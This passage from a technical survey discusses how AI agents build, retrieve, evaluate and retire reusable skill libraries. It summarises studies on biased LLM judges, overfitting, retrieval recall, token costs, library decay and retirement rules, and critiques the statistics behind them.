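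Tasks such as writing a report have no single correct output, so systems usually use a language model as judge. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) corrupted a reliable score in controlled ways to test whether a report-writing agent would still remove its bad skills if the judge were biased. The agent still removed them when false passes and false failures were equally likely. When the judge marked failures as passes, removal stopped working beyond a sharp threshold, and more data did not help.

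A judge that passes too many failures can keep a bad skill in the library. As a simplified example, suppose the system removes any skill with an observed success rate below 50 per cent, and a bad skill really succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the judge mislabels 20 per cent of successes and 20 per cent of failures, the observed rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent, and the system removes the skill. If the judge instead passes every success and half of all failures, the observed rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60 per cent, and the skill stays however often the agent uses it. If the judge passes every success, the skill stays when the false-pass rate is 37.5 per cent or higher.

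*The Blind Curator* reports that the quality of the agent's work fell only where the same bias also left the system short of new skills. Elsewhere, overall scores held steady while bad skills stayed in the library, so the fault can remain hidden. The paper proposes an audit before deployment, in which an operator plants known defects and checks how many the judge misses. This directly estimates *b* in the formula above.

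*Who Grades the Grader?* (2026) tries to improve the judge. Its system combines small detectors of specific faults until their verdicts agree with ten reference items, then audits the result on unused reference items. People can inspect the detectors, unlike the reasons behind a model's overall impression, but with only ten examples the fit could easily be poor.

### Skills that fit only their training tasks

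A skill can pass a valid test and still do poorly on new tasks because the system has overfitted it to the tasks it learned from. Piao and colleagues measured this overfitting in five self-evolving methods and in a skill written once by a model, using six benchmarks and the same model throughout. They define a skill's gain as the success rate with the skill minus the success rate without any skill, and compare the gain on training tasks with the gain on new tasks of the same kind.

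Of the 36 final skills, 21 improved results on their training tasks. Only 5 of those kept the whole gain on new tasks, while 13 kept part of it and 3 kept none. Ten of the 36 led to worse results on new tasks than using no skill. Each benchmark had only 17 to 40 test tasks, so one task could move a score by up to 5.9 points, but the pattern holds across methods.

One of SkillOpt's edits overfitted a skill to its training tasks. The skill's instructions were to create a summary file when the task required one, and the edit changed this to creating one for every task. The edit raised success on the training tasks by 5 points but lowered it on new tasks by 5. Skills that transferred badly often hard-coded column names or output files that should have depended on the task. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) adds that a skill can also contain a shortcut, such as choosing an answer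 option that recurs in the training questions.

The usual defence is to judge edits on held-out tasks, which the optimiser has not studied. *SkillEvoReg* (2026) reports an eight-round run of SkillOpt on spreadsheet tasks in which the version chosen on held-out tasks scored 54.75 per cent on the test set and the last version scored 47.00. The paper's own method limits the changes between versions, and its last version scored 59.25 with a skill less than half as long. On a mathematics benchmark, however, limiting the changes lowered the last version's score from 36.41 to 30.18.

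*SkillBoost* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constrains the search for a better skill. It first traces each failure to a part of the skill and edits only that part. It then draws on the model's general knowledge to propose several different repairs, so that the skill does not depend entirely on a handful of attempts. Finally, it accepts a repair only if performance improves and the number of newly broken tasks stays within a limit. Across 23 combinations of model and benchmark, its skills did better than those written by people or by a model in a single attempt.

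*TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard. The system deletes task names, memorised answers and environment-specific values from new skills before accepting them. This prevents copying, but it could also remove useful details such as a supplier's date format.

Held-out checks do not guarantee large gains. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) compared three optimisers with the simple skills they started from. With the optimised skills, agents solved 57 test tasks that they had failed with the starting skills, but failed 62 that they had solved before. This result is hard to reconcile with SkillOpt's large improvements, and the difference probably depends on the benchmarks and the quality of the starting skills.

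Piao and colleagues suggest storing no task-level skills. Their system keeps only a guide to writing skills. For each new task, a model follows the guide to write a skill, uses it once and throws it away. The system scored highest on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. It also let the agent check its output and retry, which the rival methods did not, so the guide may not account for the whole gain. The approach loses the benefit of storing local facts, and suits tasks whose files contain everything the agent needs.

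### How testing a fixed tool differs

Developers of a fixed tool test it before release, and every user runs the same version. When a call fails, a developer can repeat it with the same arguments and usually see the same failure. Reproducing a failure with a written skill requires the same version of the skill, the same model and the same context, and even then the model may act differently. An agent can still misuse a well-tested tool, but the developers can rule out the tool as the cause.

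Another difference is that the developers of a spreadsheet library can spread the cost of testing over all its users, while a firm with a private skill has to recover that cost through its own work. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks with a candidate skill and the same 20 without it, at 30,000 tokens per attempt, or 1.2 million tokens in total. A skill that saves a net 140 tokens per task, as in the earlier break-even example, would have to be used on about 8,600 tasks to save as many tokens as this test alone uses.

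Putting as much of a skill as possible into code reduces the amount of testing that requires an agent. A developer can test fix_dates.py like any other tool, by running it on a hundred old files without a model. Only the skill's four lines of instructions then need trials with an agent.

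## Storing skills and finding the right one

A skill that has passed every test helps only if the agent opens it for the right task. This is easy when the library contains only a skill for supplier dates, but with a thousand skills the agent needs a way to narrow the choice. How it can do that depends partly on how the library stores the skills.

### How libraries are organised

The simplest library is a flat list, such as a directory of skill folders. Adding a skill only requires adding a folder, but the list does not show which skills overlap or depend on each other. Li points out that this makes merging and removing skills harder. *Single-Agent-Skills*, a controlled experiment that Li cites, found that selection from a flat list became much worse beyond roughly 64 to 128 skills.

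A hierarchy sorts skills into groups and subgroups. A dependency graph records links between skills, such as one skill needing another. A library can use both:

```
spreadsheets/
├── cleaning/
│   ├── clean-supplier-dates
│   └── remove-duplicate-rows
└── reporting/
    └── delivery-delay-report ──needs──> clean-supplier-dates
```

A hierarchy reduces how much the model has to read. If 1,000 skills are sorted into three levels with ten choices at each, the model reads 30 short descriptions, or about 3,000 tokens, instead of about 100,000. But if the model chooses the wrong branch at any level, it won't see the right skill. A model that chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time at each level finds the right skill about 86 per cent of the time (0.95³).

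Dependency links help when a task needs a skill that its wording does not suggest. If a user asks how late each supplier was on average, the request matches the description of delivery-delay-report. The description of clean-supplier-dates does not mention delays, but the system can follow the link from delivery-delay-report and load both skills. SkillOps also records which skills are compatible, redundant or alternatives to each other. The links need upkeep, because a faulty change to clean-supplier-dates can break every skill that calls it.

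### Ways of selecting a skill

If the library is small, the harness can show the model every skill description and let it choose. Larger libraries need a search, and two kinds are common.

Keyword search looks for words that the request and the skill share. The usual scoring formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for the length of the text. Keyword search would find the skill clean-supplier-dates for a request about "real dates", but probably not for a request about deliveries in the wrong order, because that request shares no useful words with the skill's description.

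Embedding search, the method Voyager uses, can match texts that share no words. It compares the directions of two embeddings, *q* for the request and *s* for the skill:

similarity(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. However, a skill can be about the right topic and still be wrong for the task. For example, a skill for day-first dates and one for month-first dates would score almost the same for any request about dates.

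A system can therefore use search only to make a shortlist and let a model judge the candidates. The model can also run the search itself, read the results and try again with different words. Liu, Ji and colleagues compared these methods on 34,198 public skills in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026). They collected the skills from two online directories, kept those with permissive licences and removed duplicates. They added the expert-written skills that SkillsBench supplies for its tasks and measured how many of these each method found.

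The measure is recall at *k*, the share of a task's expert-written skills that appear among the first *k* results. If a task has three such skills and two are in the top five, recall at 5 is 67 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the searches in all rows except the first:

| Search method | Recall at 3 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One embedding search with the task description | 38.1% | 47.0% | 52.3% |
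| Model-run keyword search | 24.1% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| Model-run embedding search | 56.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Model-run search of both kinds, names and descriptions only | 57.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Model-run search of both kinds, including the skills' full text | 57.3% | 65.5% | 68.3% |

Letting the model run the embedding search improved recall at 3 by 18.7 percentage points. Keyword search alone did worst, even though the model could rephrase its queries. Including the full text of each skill helped only slightly, but *SkillRouter*, a study of 80,000 skills cited by Li, found that names and descriptions alone were not enough. Even the best method left about a third of the expert-written skills out of the top five.

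A search that scores each skill separately can also select skills that work badly together. Wei and colleagues' retrieval method adds skills one at a time until they fill a fixed token budget. Each candidate's score combines its similarity to the task, its past usefulness and its effect on the skills already selected. The system estimates these effects by randomly hiding some of the retrieved skills during training and comparing the results. The month-first skill scores lower if it tends to interfere with the day-first skill already in the context.

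### Four ways reuse can fail

Suppose the library contains a suitable skill for a task. The agent can still fail to benefit from it in several ways:

- **Not found.** The search returns five skills, and clean-supplier-dates is not among them.
- **Not opened.** The model sees the description of clean-supplier-dates but writes its own script instead.
- **Wrongly chosen.** The model opens a skill for American dates, whose description fits the request equally well.
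- **Applied without being adapted.** The model opens clean-supplier-dates for a new supplier whose cells also contain times, such as 03/04/2026 14:30. It runs the script unchanged, and every row fails to convert.

The first two failures determine *q* in the earlier break-even calculation, the share of relevant tasks in which the agent chooses the skill. If the search finds the skill 80 per cent of the time and the model opens it in 75 per cent of those cases, *q* is 60 per cent. Choosing the wrong skill or failing to adapt the right one can make the saving *s* negative, because the agent spends tokens on misleading instructions.

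Liu and colleagues tested how much these failures matter in practice. They argue that SkillsBench makes reuse too easy, because its expert-written skills can almost spell out the solution. In one task, the agent must find which river stations flooded and on how many days. The task's three skills contain the name of the interface that supplies the water levels, the exact address of the flood thresholds, and code for counting the flood days.

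The researchers therefore made the conditions more realistic in stages. They used 84 SkillsBench tasks and ran each three times per setting. Each model worked in its own harness: Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, Kimi K2.5 in Terminus-2 and Qwen3.5-397B in Qwen-Code. The table gives the percentage of runs that passed, and the last column gives the percentage of Claude's runs in which it opened at least one skill:

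| Skills available | Claude | Kimi | Qwen | Claude opened a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written, with an instruction to open all of them | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 | As instructed |
| Expert-written, model decides | 51.2 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 62 |
| Five found by search, expert-written skills in the collection | 40.1 | 33.5 | 26.7 | 44 |
| Five found by search, expert-written skills removed | 38.4 | 19.8 | 19.7 | 16 |
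| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 | 0 |

In another setting, the researchers gave the models the expert-written skills directly, along with enough similar public skills to make five in total. Claude's pass rate fell from 51.2 to 43.5 per cent, and the share of runs in which it opened all the expert-written skills fell from 49 to 31 per cent.

Skills raised Claude's score by at most 20 percentage points, from 35.4 to 55.4 per cent. Claude lost 4.2 points of this gain when it could decide which skills to open, another 7.7 when it had to pick them out from similar ones, and a further 3.4 when it had to search for them. In this experiment, Claude therefore lost more by ignoring skills it had been given than by failing to find them. The order of the settings affects this breakdown, however, because failing to find a skill doesn't lower the score if Claude would have ignored that skill anyway.

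Without the expert-written skills, Claude's remaining advantage was 3 points, or about eight of 252 runs, which could be chance. Kimi and Qwen did slightly worse than with no skills. The researchers suggest that weaker models are more likely to follow unhelpful instructions. Opening more skills was not enough either. When Kimi had the expert-written skills and could decide whether to open them, it opened one in 86 per cent of runs, far more often than Claude. Its pass rate was still almost the same as when it was told to open them all.

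Li's survey describes a similar gap between skill use and benefit in *SkillFlow-Bench*, where agents build up skills over a series of tasks. Kimi K2.5 used skills in 67 per cent of cases but gained only 0.6 points, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 6 points lower with skills. In *SRA*, another study Li cites, agents loaded skills at similar rates whether or not the right skill was available or needed.

### Adapting a skill before using it

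One remedy is to rewrite the retrieved skills for the task. In Liu and colleagues' version, the agent reads the task and the skills it found, attempts a solution and judges the result without access to the real tests. It then combines the useful parts into a new set of skills and starts again. In one programming task, the original run opened only one of two relevant skills and failed. The rewritten skill combined material from both, and the new solution passed every test.

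When the collection included the expert-written skills, rewriting raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1 to 48.2 per cent and the share of runs in which it opened a skill from 44 to 72 per cent. Kimi's pass rate fell from 33.5 to 26.7 per cent, perhaps because it misjudged which skills were useful. Without the expert-written skills, rewriting did not help Claude, whose pass rate went from 38.4 to 37.9 per cent. The agent rewrites the skills its search finds, so it cannot easily make up for missing ones.

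Terminal-Bench 2.0 was not designed for skills and has no expert-written ones. Claude passed 57.7 per cent of its tasks without skills, 61.4 per cent with retrieved skills and 65.5 per cent with rewritten ones. A GPT-5.4 judge rated the relevance and coverage of public skills 4.02 out of 5 for these tasks, compared with 3.49 for SkillsBench without the expert-written skills. Each rewrite requires an extra attempt at the task, so rewriting suits difficult tasks better than routine ones. Improving each skill in advance, without knowing the task, avoids the extra attempt and raised Claude's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 63.3 per cent.

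### How tools and skills fill the context

Fixed toolsets can also become too large. Unlike skills, which load in stages, tool definitions normally stay in the context throughout the session. Anthropic's November 2025 engineering post *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of an agent connected to five MCP servers with 58 tools in total. The tool definitions use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts, or about 950 per tool. The same space would hold descriptions of about 550 skills.

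An opened skill can take up more space than a tool, however. A tool with a 950-token definition uses all of those tokens in every session. A skill of median length uses 100 tokens in every session and another 1,200 when the agent opens it. The skill takes up less space on average unless the agent opens it in more than about 71 per cent of sessions ((950 − 100) / 1,200). Procedures that the agent needs in almost every session may therefore take up less space as tools.

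Long tool lists can also cause mistakes. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names, such as notification-send-user and notification-send-channel.

### Tool search and calling tools from code

Anthropic's first remedy, tool search, treats tools more like skills. The developer marks most tools for deferred loading, so the model's context initially contains only a search tool of about 500 tokens and a few frequently used tools. To do something on GitHub, for example, the model searches for "github", and the system adds the definitions of the matching tools to the context. A typical search returns three to five tools, or about 3,000 tokens. In Anthropic's example, tool search reduces the context used before any work begins from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

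In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search also raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49 to 74 per cent and Opus 4.5's from 79.5 to 88.1 per cent. The newer model gained less, so the benefit may shrink as models get better at handling long lists of tools. But tool search adds a step and can miss a tool, just as a skill search can miss a skill. Anthropic recommends keeping the three to five most-used tools loaded, and expects tool search to help little when an agent has fewer than ten tools.

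The second remedy is to let the model call tools from code. Normally, every tool result passes through the context. To find out which of 20 employees exceeded their travel budget, an agent would fetch 20 lists of expenses, more than 2,000 items in total, and add them up in its reasoning. With programmatic tool calling, it writes a script that fetches the lists, calculates the totals and prints only the names of those over budget. On complex research tasks, this cut average token use by 37 per cent, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on an internal test of knowledge retrieval rose from 25.6 to 28.5 per cent. Both features became generally available in February 2026.

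Code can also replace the list of definitions. In a post published earlier in November 2025, Anthropic proposed presenting each tool as a code file in a folder. The agent lists the folder, reads the files it needs and writes a program that calls them. In Anthropic's example, this reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The example is an illustration, not a measurement across tasks.

AIMultiple, an industry research firm, measured a smaller but still large saving. In its test, calling tools from code cut input tokens from 771,000 to 165,000 but used 2.2 times as many output tokens, because the model had to write the programs. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the total cost still falls by roughly 70 per cent. Mak and colleagues also found lower costs for programs limited to typed tools.

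Unlike direct tool calls, running code requires a sandbox, resource limits and monitoring. As Anthropic notes, an agent that runs code can save a working program as a function with its own SKILL.md file, so running code to manage a large fixed toolset can also produce a skill library.

### What happens to old tasks when the library grows

Adding tools or skills could make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 802 tasks, 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents to which a lead agent can delegate work. The tasks come from two existing benchmarks. EnterpriseOps-Gym simulates business software, and Agents' Last Exam covers a wide range of computer work.

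The researchers divided the material into 17 streams, each of which grows in three to six stages. They released the most frequently needed tools first and never removed any. Each task enters at the first stage where everything it needs is available. In one business stream, the agent starts with 25 tools and then has 35, 46 and finally 61, while a task needs about ten on average.

Neither source benchmark had a skill library, so the researchers built one. For the business tasks, they moved step-by-step procedures out of the system prompts and into separate skills. They matched skills to tasks by finding keywords that appeared both in a skill and in the tests that check the task's result. This matching is approximate, so a task may not need every skill assigned to it.

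At each stage, a fresh agent with no memory of earlier stages attempts all the tasks released so far. For the group of tasks that enters at stage *i*, let *n*ᵢ be the number of tasks, P(i, i) the pass rate at that stage and P(T, i) the pass rate on the same tasks at the final stage *T*. The average change is

Σ nᵢ (P(T, i) − P(i, i)) / Σ nᵢ

where the sums cover every group except the last. A negative result means that the agent became worse at old tasks, although its model had not changed and everything it needed was still available. The researchers call this harness-induced forgetting. Their headline figures are drops of 12.1 per cent for tools, 13.8 per cent for skills and 46.4 per cent for specialist agents.

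They also report that a larger skill library had "little aggregate effect". For this comparison, they gave agents either only the tools or skills matched to each task or the whole collection available at that stage. These are the results on the business tasks, where all the agents used GPT-5:

| What grows | Pass rate, matched items only | Pass rate, whole collection | Tokens, matched items only | Tokens, whole collection |
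|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0% | 30.2% | 27.2 million | 75.8 million |
| Skills | 18.9% | 18.9% | 29.9 million | 31.0 million |

The full tool catalogue improved results, probably because tools outside the matched set were sometimes useful, but it nearly tripled token use. The full skill library did not change the pass rate and increased token use by only 4 per cent. These results are consistent with the different ways tools and skills load, although the experiments used different tasks and harnesses.

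The 13.8 per cent drop and the unchanged pass rate can both be correct. The drop compares pass rates on old tasks before and after the library grew, while the unchanged pass rate compares matched skills with the whole library across all tasks. The drop is almost certainly relative to the original pass rate, because a fall of 46.4 percentage points would be impossible for systems that solve fewer than one task in five.

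Of the 148 business tasks in the skill test, 106 entered before the final stage. Suppose an agent solves 20 of these with matched skills only, 22 when they first appear and 19 with the final library. The drop from 22 to 19 is 13.6 per cent, but the agent solves only one fewer task with the final library than with matched skills. New tasks or chance could easily cancel out that one-task difference.

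The evidence for forgetting caused by skills is weak. In their summary, Ke and colleagues report a maximum drop of only 4.0 per cent for skills and 5.3 per cent for tools, and they do not explain why these are so far below the headline figures. GPT-5 also opened almost none of the skills at the final stage, so the extra ones are unlikely to have confused it much. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened 82 per cent of the matched skills it was offered, and Claude Code opened 15 per cent.

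The libraries were also small, ending with 9 to 13 skills per stream, well below the 64 to 128 at which Li reports that flat lists become a problem. Yet Liu and colleagues found a clear loss with only five skills in the context. Their search picked the extra skills for their similarity to the task, which suggests a few close alternatives can do more harm than many unrelated skills.

Ke and colleagues then let agents learn as the library grew. One method, GEPA, rewrites the agent's standing instructions in response to feedback. When GPT-5 practised with only the matched skills, GEPA raised the share of skills the model opened to 31 per cent and its pass rate on the business tasks from 18.9 to 23.0 per cent, even though the final test used the full library. Practising with the full library gave a slightly higher pass rate, 24.1 per cent, but took 4.1 hours instead of 2.9.

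Agents that wrote their own skills had mixed results. Codex with GPT-5 solved 16.9 per cent of the business tasks with an empty library, 11.5 per cent with skills written in one attempt, and 22.1 per cent with skills revised using a teacher's feedback on batches of tasks. When the agent learned from the same experience all at once instead of in stages, it solved 23.6 per cent. This 1.5-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence that building a library gradually makes the skills worse.

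## Revising and retiring stored skills

The skills in EvoHarnessBench stayed correct as the library grew. In an office that keeps a library for a year, some stored skills will also stop working, and the system has to detect and repair or remove them.

### How a library decays

A skill can fail without anyone editing it. For example, clean-supplier-dates depends on the supplier's date format, the spreadsheet package that fix_dates.py imports, and the layout of the file. Li warns that if one of these changes, the skill can still appear valid but do the wrong thing.

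Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, built a monitor called SkillGuard to detect such changes. Simpler checks, which test whether values in a skill such as version numbers are still current, produced 40 per cent false positives because they ignore what each value is for. A skill may require a certain version of a package or only mention it in an example. SkillGuard extracts the assumptions that the skill relies on and checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, and with the best model it detected 76 per cent of known changes. This works for packages and web services because a program can look up their current state. Nobody publishes a supplier's date format, so the agent can notice that change only in the files or in its own results.

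A growing library also fills with near-duplicates. An agent might write a separate date skill for each supplier when a single skill with a parameter would do. *SkillFlow* (2026) reports that the strongest libraries contained one or a few skills that the agent kept revising as new variants of a task appeared. It also reports that errors in a stored skill often carry over to later tasks.

Repeated editing can also make a single skill worse. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words, including repairs for particular cells such as P6:Q6. Another edit fixed a failure but weakened the skill's earlier method for calculating bonuses.

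An edit to one skill can also break another. Suppose the agent changes fix_dates.py so that it blanks out any cell it cannot convert. The date skill still passes its own tests, but delivery-delay-report reads the converted file and treats a blank date as a delivery that has not arrived, so its averages are now wrong.

Finally, the firm may replace the model, and the new one may not need a skill or may follow it less well. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues use the title phrase for the gradual decline of an unmanaged library. In their account, skills pile up and nothing removes the ones that fail, so searches get worse, the agent receives skills that do not fit the task, and its scores stop improving.

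### Skill technical debt

An agent may notice a faulty result and correct it by hand, but the faulty skill stays in the library and causes the same problem next time. Such defects make up the skill technical debt that *SkillOps* describes. To find them, its system records five things about each skill: the conditions it needs, the operation it performs, the output it produces, a validator that checks the output, and its known ways of failing. It then calculates five measures between 0 and 1:

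- *U*, the share of recent calls in which the skill succeeded
- *R*, how many near-identical skills the library contains
- *C*, the share of its links to other skills in which the output of one fits the input of the next
- *F*, its failure rate
- *G*, which is 1 if the skill has no validator and 0 if it has one

With equal weights, the health of a skill is

(U + (1 − R) + C + (1 − F) + (1 − G)) / 5

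If the date skill succeeds in 90 per cent of calls, has no duplicates, fits the skills around it and lacks a validator, its health is (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0) / 5 = 0.76. Adding a validator raises it to 0.96, even if the validator checks only that the output file exists.

The system can merge duplicates, repair a skill, add a validator, or add an adapter that converts one skill's output into the form another expects. It retires a skill only if it is rarely useful and has a duplicate. These decisions follow fixed rules and need almost no calls to a language model, but the rules can miss duplicates that are worded differently.

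An agent with the whole system and a library of 200 skills completed 79.5 per cent of ALFWorld's household tasks, compared with 70.6 per cent for the best rival. Without maintenance it completed 71.9 per cent, and without the system's planner 15.7 per cent. When the researchers gave the cleaned library to seven other agents, their scores rose by 0 to 2.9 points. Experts wrote all 200 skills, so there may have been little to repair.

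In another test, the researchers enlarged the library to 2,000 skills by adding deliberately damaged copies, which made 90 per cent of it defective. The score of an agent that relied on search dropped from 43.4 to 35.9 per cent, while that of an agent that let a model choose the skills dropped only from 51.0 to 49.4. This suggests that defective skills do the most harm when no model reviews the search results.

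The evidence is also limited because the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and compared its planned actions with a reference sequence instead of carrying them out. They took the skills from SkillsBench, whose tasks range from finance to software engineering, so it is unclear how much the skills' content helped with household chores.

### Correcting the conditions of use

A stored skill may contain a sound method but apply it in the wrong cases. *Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each skill a rubric, a list of conditions and weighted criteria that a program can check against the record of a task. For the date skill, one criterion could be that the agent found a row whose first number is above 12 before converting the column.

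After each task, the system compares the rubric result with the real outcome. A run passes the rubric if it meets at least 70 per cent of the weighted criteria and violates no mandatory ones. The rubric may be too permissive if a run passes but the task fails, or too strict if the run does not pass but the task succeeds. In both cases a language model proposes a revision.

The system tests each proposed revision on stored runs. It discards the revision if the rubric matches the outcomes less often than before, rejects a larger share of successful runs, or has lower balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes that the rubric passes and the share of failures that it rejects.

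Suppose the agent has converted eight European files correctly and two American files wrongly, and the current rubric passes all ten. It is wrong about two of them, and its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent. With the added criterion about a number above 12, the rubric rejects both American files, but it also rejects one European file in which every delivery fell before the 13th and the agent guessed correctly. The revision reduces the errors from two to one and raises balanced accuracy to 94 per cent. The system still does not adopt it, because it rejects one of the eight successes and the old rubric rejected none.

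The strict test seems to help. Without it, the system accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one measure worse, and the agent completed 75.0 per cent of ALFWorld tasks. With it, the system accepted ten revisions, and the agent completed 95.3 per cent. A version that added skills but never revised any completed 68.8 per cent, less than the 73.4 per cent for a library that never changed.

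These differences overstate the effect of the library, because the system trains the agent's model by reinforcement learning at the same time. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues froze the trained model and changed only its library. The model completed 78.6 per cent of tasks without skills, 89.0 per cent with the initial library and 95.3 per cent with the final one, so changes to the library added 6.3 points. The final library had about 200 entries. Skill1, which filled its library to a limit of 5,000 skills, did slightly better on ALFWorld (97.5 per cent) and slightly worse on the simulated shop WebShop (82.9 against 85.9 per cent).

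### Ratchet: retiring skills by their results

Skill-V improves its existing skills, while *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on removing skills that do not work and keeps the model frozen. Its main test uses short Python programming tasks from the MBPP+ benchmark. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 five times on each of 378 tasks, discarded those it always solved and sampled 100 from the rest. The system learns from 60 of these, and the researchers measure its progress on the other 40.

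Each of the 100 rounds works like this:

1. The model attempts the 40 held-out tasks with the current library. For each task, it first chooses one skill or none. If the library has more than 20 skills, it chooses from a shortlist.
2. It attempts the 60 training tasks in the same way.
3. For every failure on a training task, the model, now in the role of critic, judges whether the skill helped or hurt. It also gives the type of failure a short label.
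4. The system merges labels that mean nearly the same thing and groups the failures of the last six rounds by label. If a group has at least three failures and no existing skill covers it, the model writes a skill for it. It writes at most two per round.
5. The system scores each skill as (successes − failures) / trials. It retires a skill that has had at least 100 trials and scores −0.10 or lower. If the library would exceed 50 active skills, the one with the lowest score goes too.

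A retired skill stays in the database with its record, so the system could reinstate it. If the held-out pass rate stays more than 0.10 below its best value for five rounds in a row, the system restores the library from the best round. The held-out tasks can therefore influence the library, although the model never writes skills from them.

A skill for the supplier's dates would be created only after three similar failures. It would mostly list pitfalls, such as assuming that the month comes first, and end with a check to make before returning the answer.

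The pass rate on the held-out tasks, averaged over three runs, rose from 0.258 in the first round to 0.584 in the last ten. The model wrote about 152 skills per run, and the system retired 89 of them. The model used a skill in about 73 per cent of held-out tasks.

### Which parts of Ratchet mattered

Zhang and colleagues changed one component at a time. The gain in the table is the average pass rate in the last ten rounds minus the average in the first ten:

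| Version | Gain |
|---|---|
| Standard version | +0.328 |
| Model never receives a skill | +0.002 |
| System inserts the top search result, with no choice by the model | +0.077 |
| No guide to writing skills | +0.187 |
| Harsh retirement: after 20 trials, at a score of 0 or lower | −0.019 |
| No merging of similar failure labels | +0.374 |
| New skills even for failures that an existing skill covers | +0.363 |
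| Limit of 100 active skills instead of 50 | +0.317 |
| Model rewrites the guide every ten rounds | +0.372 |

Letting the model decline a skill accounted for about three quarters of the gain. The guide to writing skills accounted for 43 per cent, but this part of the gain does not come from experience, because the guide is a page of instructions that the system has from the start. Preventing duplicates did not help on this small set of tasks.

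Harsh retirement erased the gain. The fall of 0.019 is less than one task in 40, so it shows that the library was useless but not that it did harm. Zhang and colleagues conclude that retirement is essential, but they never ran a version without it. Their figure for an agent with "no librarian", +0.002, comes from the version where the model never received a skill. The experiment therefore shows that bad retirement can ruin a library, but it did not test whether a library decays without retirement.

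### The guaranteed floor

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a limited library with a retirement rule cannot fall too far below the performance of the model alone. Let *p*₀ be the model's chance of passing a task without a skill and E[p₀] its average over all tasks. Their lower bound for the expected pass rate is

E[p₀] − (τ + ε) − Cδ

The terms come from three steps:

1. The system retires skills with a score of −τ or lower, so the estimated contribution of each remaining skill is above −τ. Here τ = 0.10.
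2. An estimate from *N* trials can be wrong by some amount ε. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its true value, gives ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2N). With N = 100 and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.20. The true contribution is therefore above −0.30.
3. This fails for any one skill with a probability of at most δ, and for at least one of *C* skills with a probability of at most *C*δ. With C = 50, that is 0.05. In the worst case, the agent then fails every task, which lowers the expected pass rate by up to 0.05.

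With these values, the bound allows the pass rate to fall up to 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35 below the rate without skills. The model passed 0.258 of the coding tasks without skills, so the floor is −0.092, which guarantees nothing because a pass rate cannot be negative. For a model that passes 0.65 of its tasks without skills, the floor would be 0.30.

The true floor is even lower because the formula for ε applies to trials scored 0 or 1, while Ratchet scores a success as +1 and a failure as −1. This doubles the range and therefore ε, so the allowed fall is about 0.54. Skills with fewer than 100 trials have no guarantee.

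### What the retirement score measures

The proof also assumes that the score estimates a skill's gain over having no skill. It does not. If the agent passes a share *p* of the tasks on which it uses a skill, the score averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The pass rate without the skill does not appear in it:

| Pass rate without the skill | Pass rate with it | Real gain | Expected score | After 100 trials |
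|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | Retired |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 | Kept |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.4 | Kept |

In effect, Ratchet removes any skill whose tasks succeed 45 per cent of the time or less. This removes helpful skills on hard tasks and keeps harmful ones on easy tasks.

Harsh retirement may have failed partly because it removes skills that succeed half the time, which would be nearly double the model's unaided rate on these tasks. The standard version probably did better partly because it kept such skills in use for longer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to chance, because 20 trials are too few to judge a skill.

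To score a skill fairly, the system needs to compare pass rates with and without it, much as SkillGen does before admitting a skill. The system could leave the skill out on a random share of the tasks that call for it, but this takes many trials. With 50 tasks in each group, a rise in pass rate from 0.2 to 0.4 would be distinguishable from chance only about six times in ten. In the earlier break-even example, the agent used the skill in 3 per cent of its tasks, so it would need about 3,300 tasks to reach Ratchet's minimum of 100 trials. The skill for a weekly supplier file would take almost two years to reach it. Statistical retirement therefore suits libraries whose skills are used often. A small office would do better to rerun its old test files after every change.

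### A library without tools

In the main test, the model wrote each program in a single call and could not run it or try again. This isolates the effect of the skills, but it does not compare a library with a toolset. A model with a code interpreter could have caught some of the same mistakes by running its code, and the test does not show how much the library would add to that.

Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller test with Claude Code, which has tools, on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The system learned from 90 tasks, and its pass rate on the other 60 rose from 0.65 to a peak of 0.87 within 20 rounds. They report only the peak, which overstates progress because it is the best of many rounds. In the MBPP+ test, for example, the version without skills peaked at 0.375 even though it did not improve on average. On 60 tasks, picking the best of 20 rounds could add up to about 0.11 by luck.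 The remaining gain suggests that skills can help an agent that already has tools, but the researchers ran no control to confirm it.

### Other rules for retirement

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, use a running average of the results of the tasks in which the agent loaded a skill. Each update gives a weight of 0.4 to the latest average *r*:

new score = 0.6 × old score + 0.4 × r

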